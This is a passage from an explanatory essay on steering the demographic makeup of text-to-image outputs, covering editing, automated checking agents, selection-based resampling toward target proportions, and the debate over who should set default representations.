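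Layouts and reference images give the model information that words convey poorly. An outline shows which person is the doctor, and a photograph shows what she looks like. But MultiBind showed that generators can still blend faces even when each person has a reference image. Users also need a suitable photograph, which they may not have if the person is imaginary.

Editing lets a user keep a good picture and correct one part of it. This can be easier than writing a better prompt, partly because generators often draw things that users ask them to leave out. For example, asking for "no headwrap" may add one. The edit may also change the doctor's face, so T-DIG's editing version penalises large differences from the original.

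Automated checking makes editing more powerful. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes an agent that can generate or edit up to five times and then submits the picture it selects, which need not be the last. Using a Qwen generator, it scored 84.3 on GenEval 2. The original Qwen-Image scored 33.8 without such help in Kamath and colleagues' tests, though the generator versions may differ. The score combines a checking model's confidence in each element of a picture:

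$$g = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big)^{1/K}$$

Here p_k is the probability that the checking model assigns to the correct answer about element k. A picture with four elements at 100% and a fifth at 10% still scores 63%, so a score of 84.3 doesn't mean that 84% of pictures were entirely right. GenEval 2 also contains no demographic instructions.

*EPIC* (2026), which also has a multimodal language model check pictures during generation, reached 90.0% on the older GenEval test with an average of 1.65 runs of the image model per prompt. Picking the best of many pictures scored higher. The difference is weak evidence about which approach is better, because current generators have nearly solved that test. People judged 96.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures to be correct after prompt rewriting.

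Selection is the simplest remedy with a closed product. If 43% of pictures are entirely right and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one such picture in five is 1 − 0.57⁵ = 94%. But an average of 43% can include prompts that never work, such as "a woman mover" with Qwen-Image, and selection can't help with those.

For a set, selection can also correct the proportions. Jiang and colleagues' method first draws a list of wanted attributes from the user's target mix, then keeps generating until it has a picture for each item on the list. For a large set, the number of pictures it must generate for each one it returns is roughly

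$$\max_i \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where q_i is the target share of group i and p_i is the share the model draws. If a user wants half the doctors to be women and the model draws 10% women, this is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Combining selection with prompts that named each group worked better than either would alone. It brought the headshots very close to the target with about three generated pictures per returned picture for HiDream and Qwen, and about five for Flux. HiDream's group photos needed about 12. The proportions are only as accurate as the annotator.

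### Who should choose when the user doesn't

If the user doesn't specify a person's demographic traits, the system still has to choose them. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) treats these choices as errors. If "a doctor" consistently produces a man, the paper calls his gender an attribute hallucination, which it distinguishes from getting a requested gender wrong. But a realistic picture of a doctor has to show hair, skin and an apparent age, so the definition, taken literally, would make every such picture wrong. The criticism makes more sense when applied to a set of pictures in which every doctor is a man.

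Leaving the choice to the training data isn't neutral either. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model using only four specific labels (white dog, black dog, white cat and black cat), then prompted it with "cat". The correct output depends on how common black cats and white cats are, which this kind of training doesn't teach the model. With strong guidance, its samples had almost no variety and fell between the two kinds of cat, where there was hardly any training data. Real generators train on both short and long captions, so the problem should be milder, but their defaults may not match even their training data.

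Developers have a strong claim to set the default because most users never will. Developers can also test it on many prompts and correct it for everyone at once. The argument against this is that it imposes one view of fair representation on users in very different countries, often without their knowledge. Gemini's images of soldiers show how widely a mistake can spread when a company sets the default for everyone.

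Nizam and Davis want users to choose the target and see how closely the pictures match it. This opens the choice to challenge, but it takes effort and lets users deliberately exclude groups, a risk Nizam and Davis acknowledge. Someone still has to choose a default. Their system uses equal shares of six skin types when it finds no reliable statistics, unless the user changes the setting.

Statistics alone can't determine the right target. A target for doctors could match the demographics of doctors in one country or worldwide, but either would reproduce existing barriers to becoming a doctor. Nizam and Davis reject arrest records as a target for "a person suspected of a crime" because the records partly reflect how the police work. Equal shares avoid that problem but can be wrong for a particular place or period.

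Part of this dispute is factual, and experiments could show how often users change a default they can see and whether skewed pictures affect what people believe about a profession. If almost nobody changed the setting, the developer's choice would matter nearly as much as it does now. The rest of the dispute is about whether pictures should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be, and better generators won't resolve that. Jiang and colleagues take no position on the right target, and their method works with any target.
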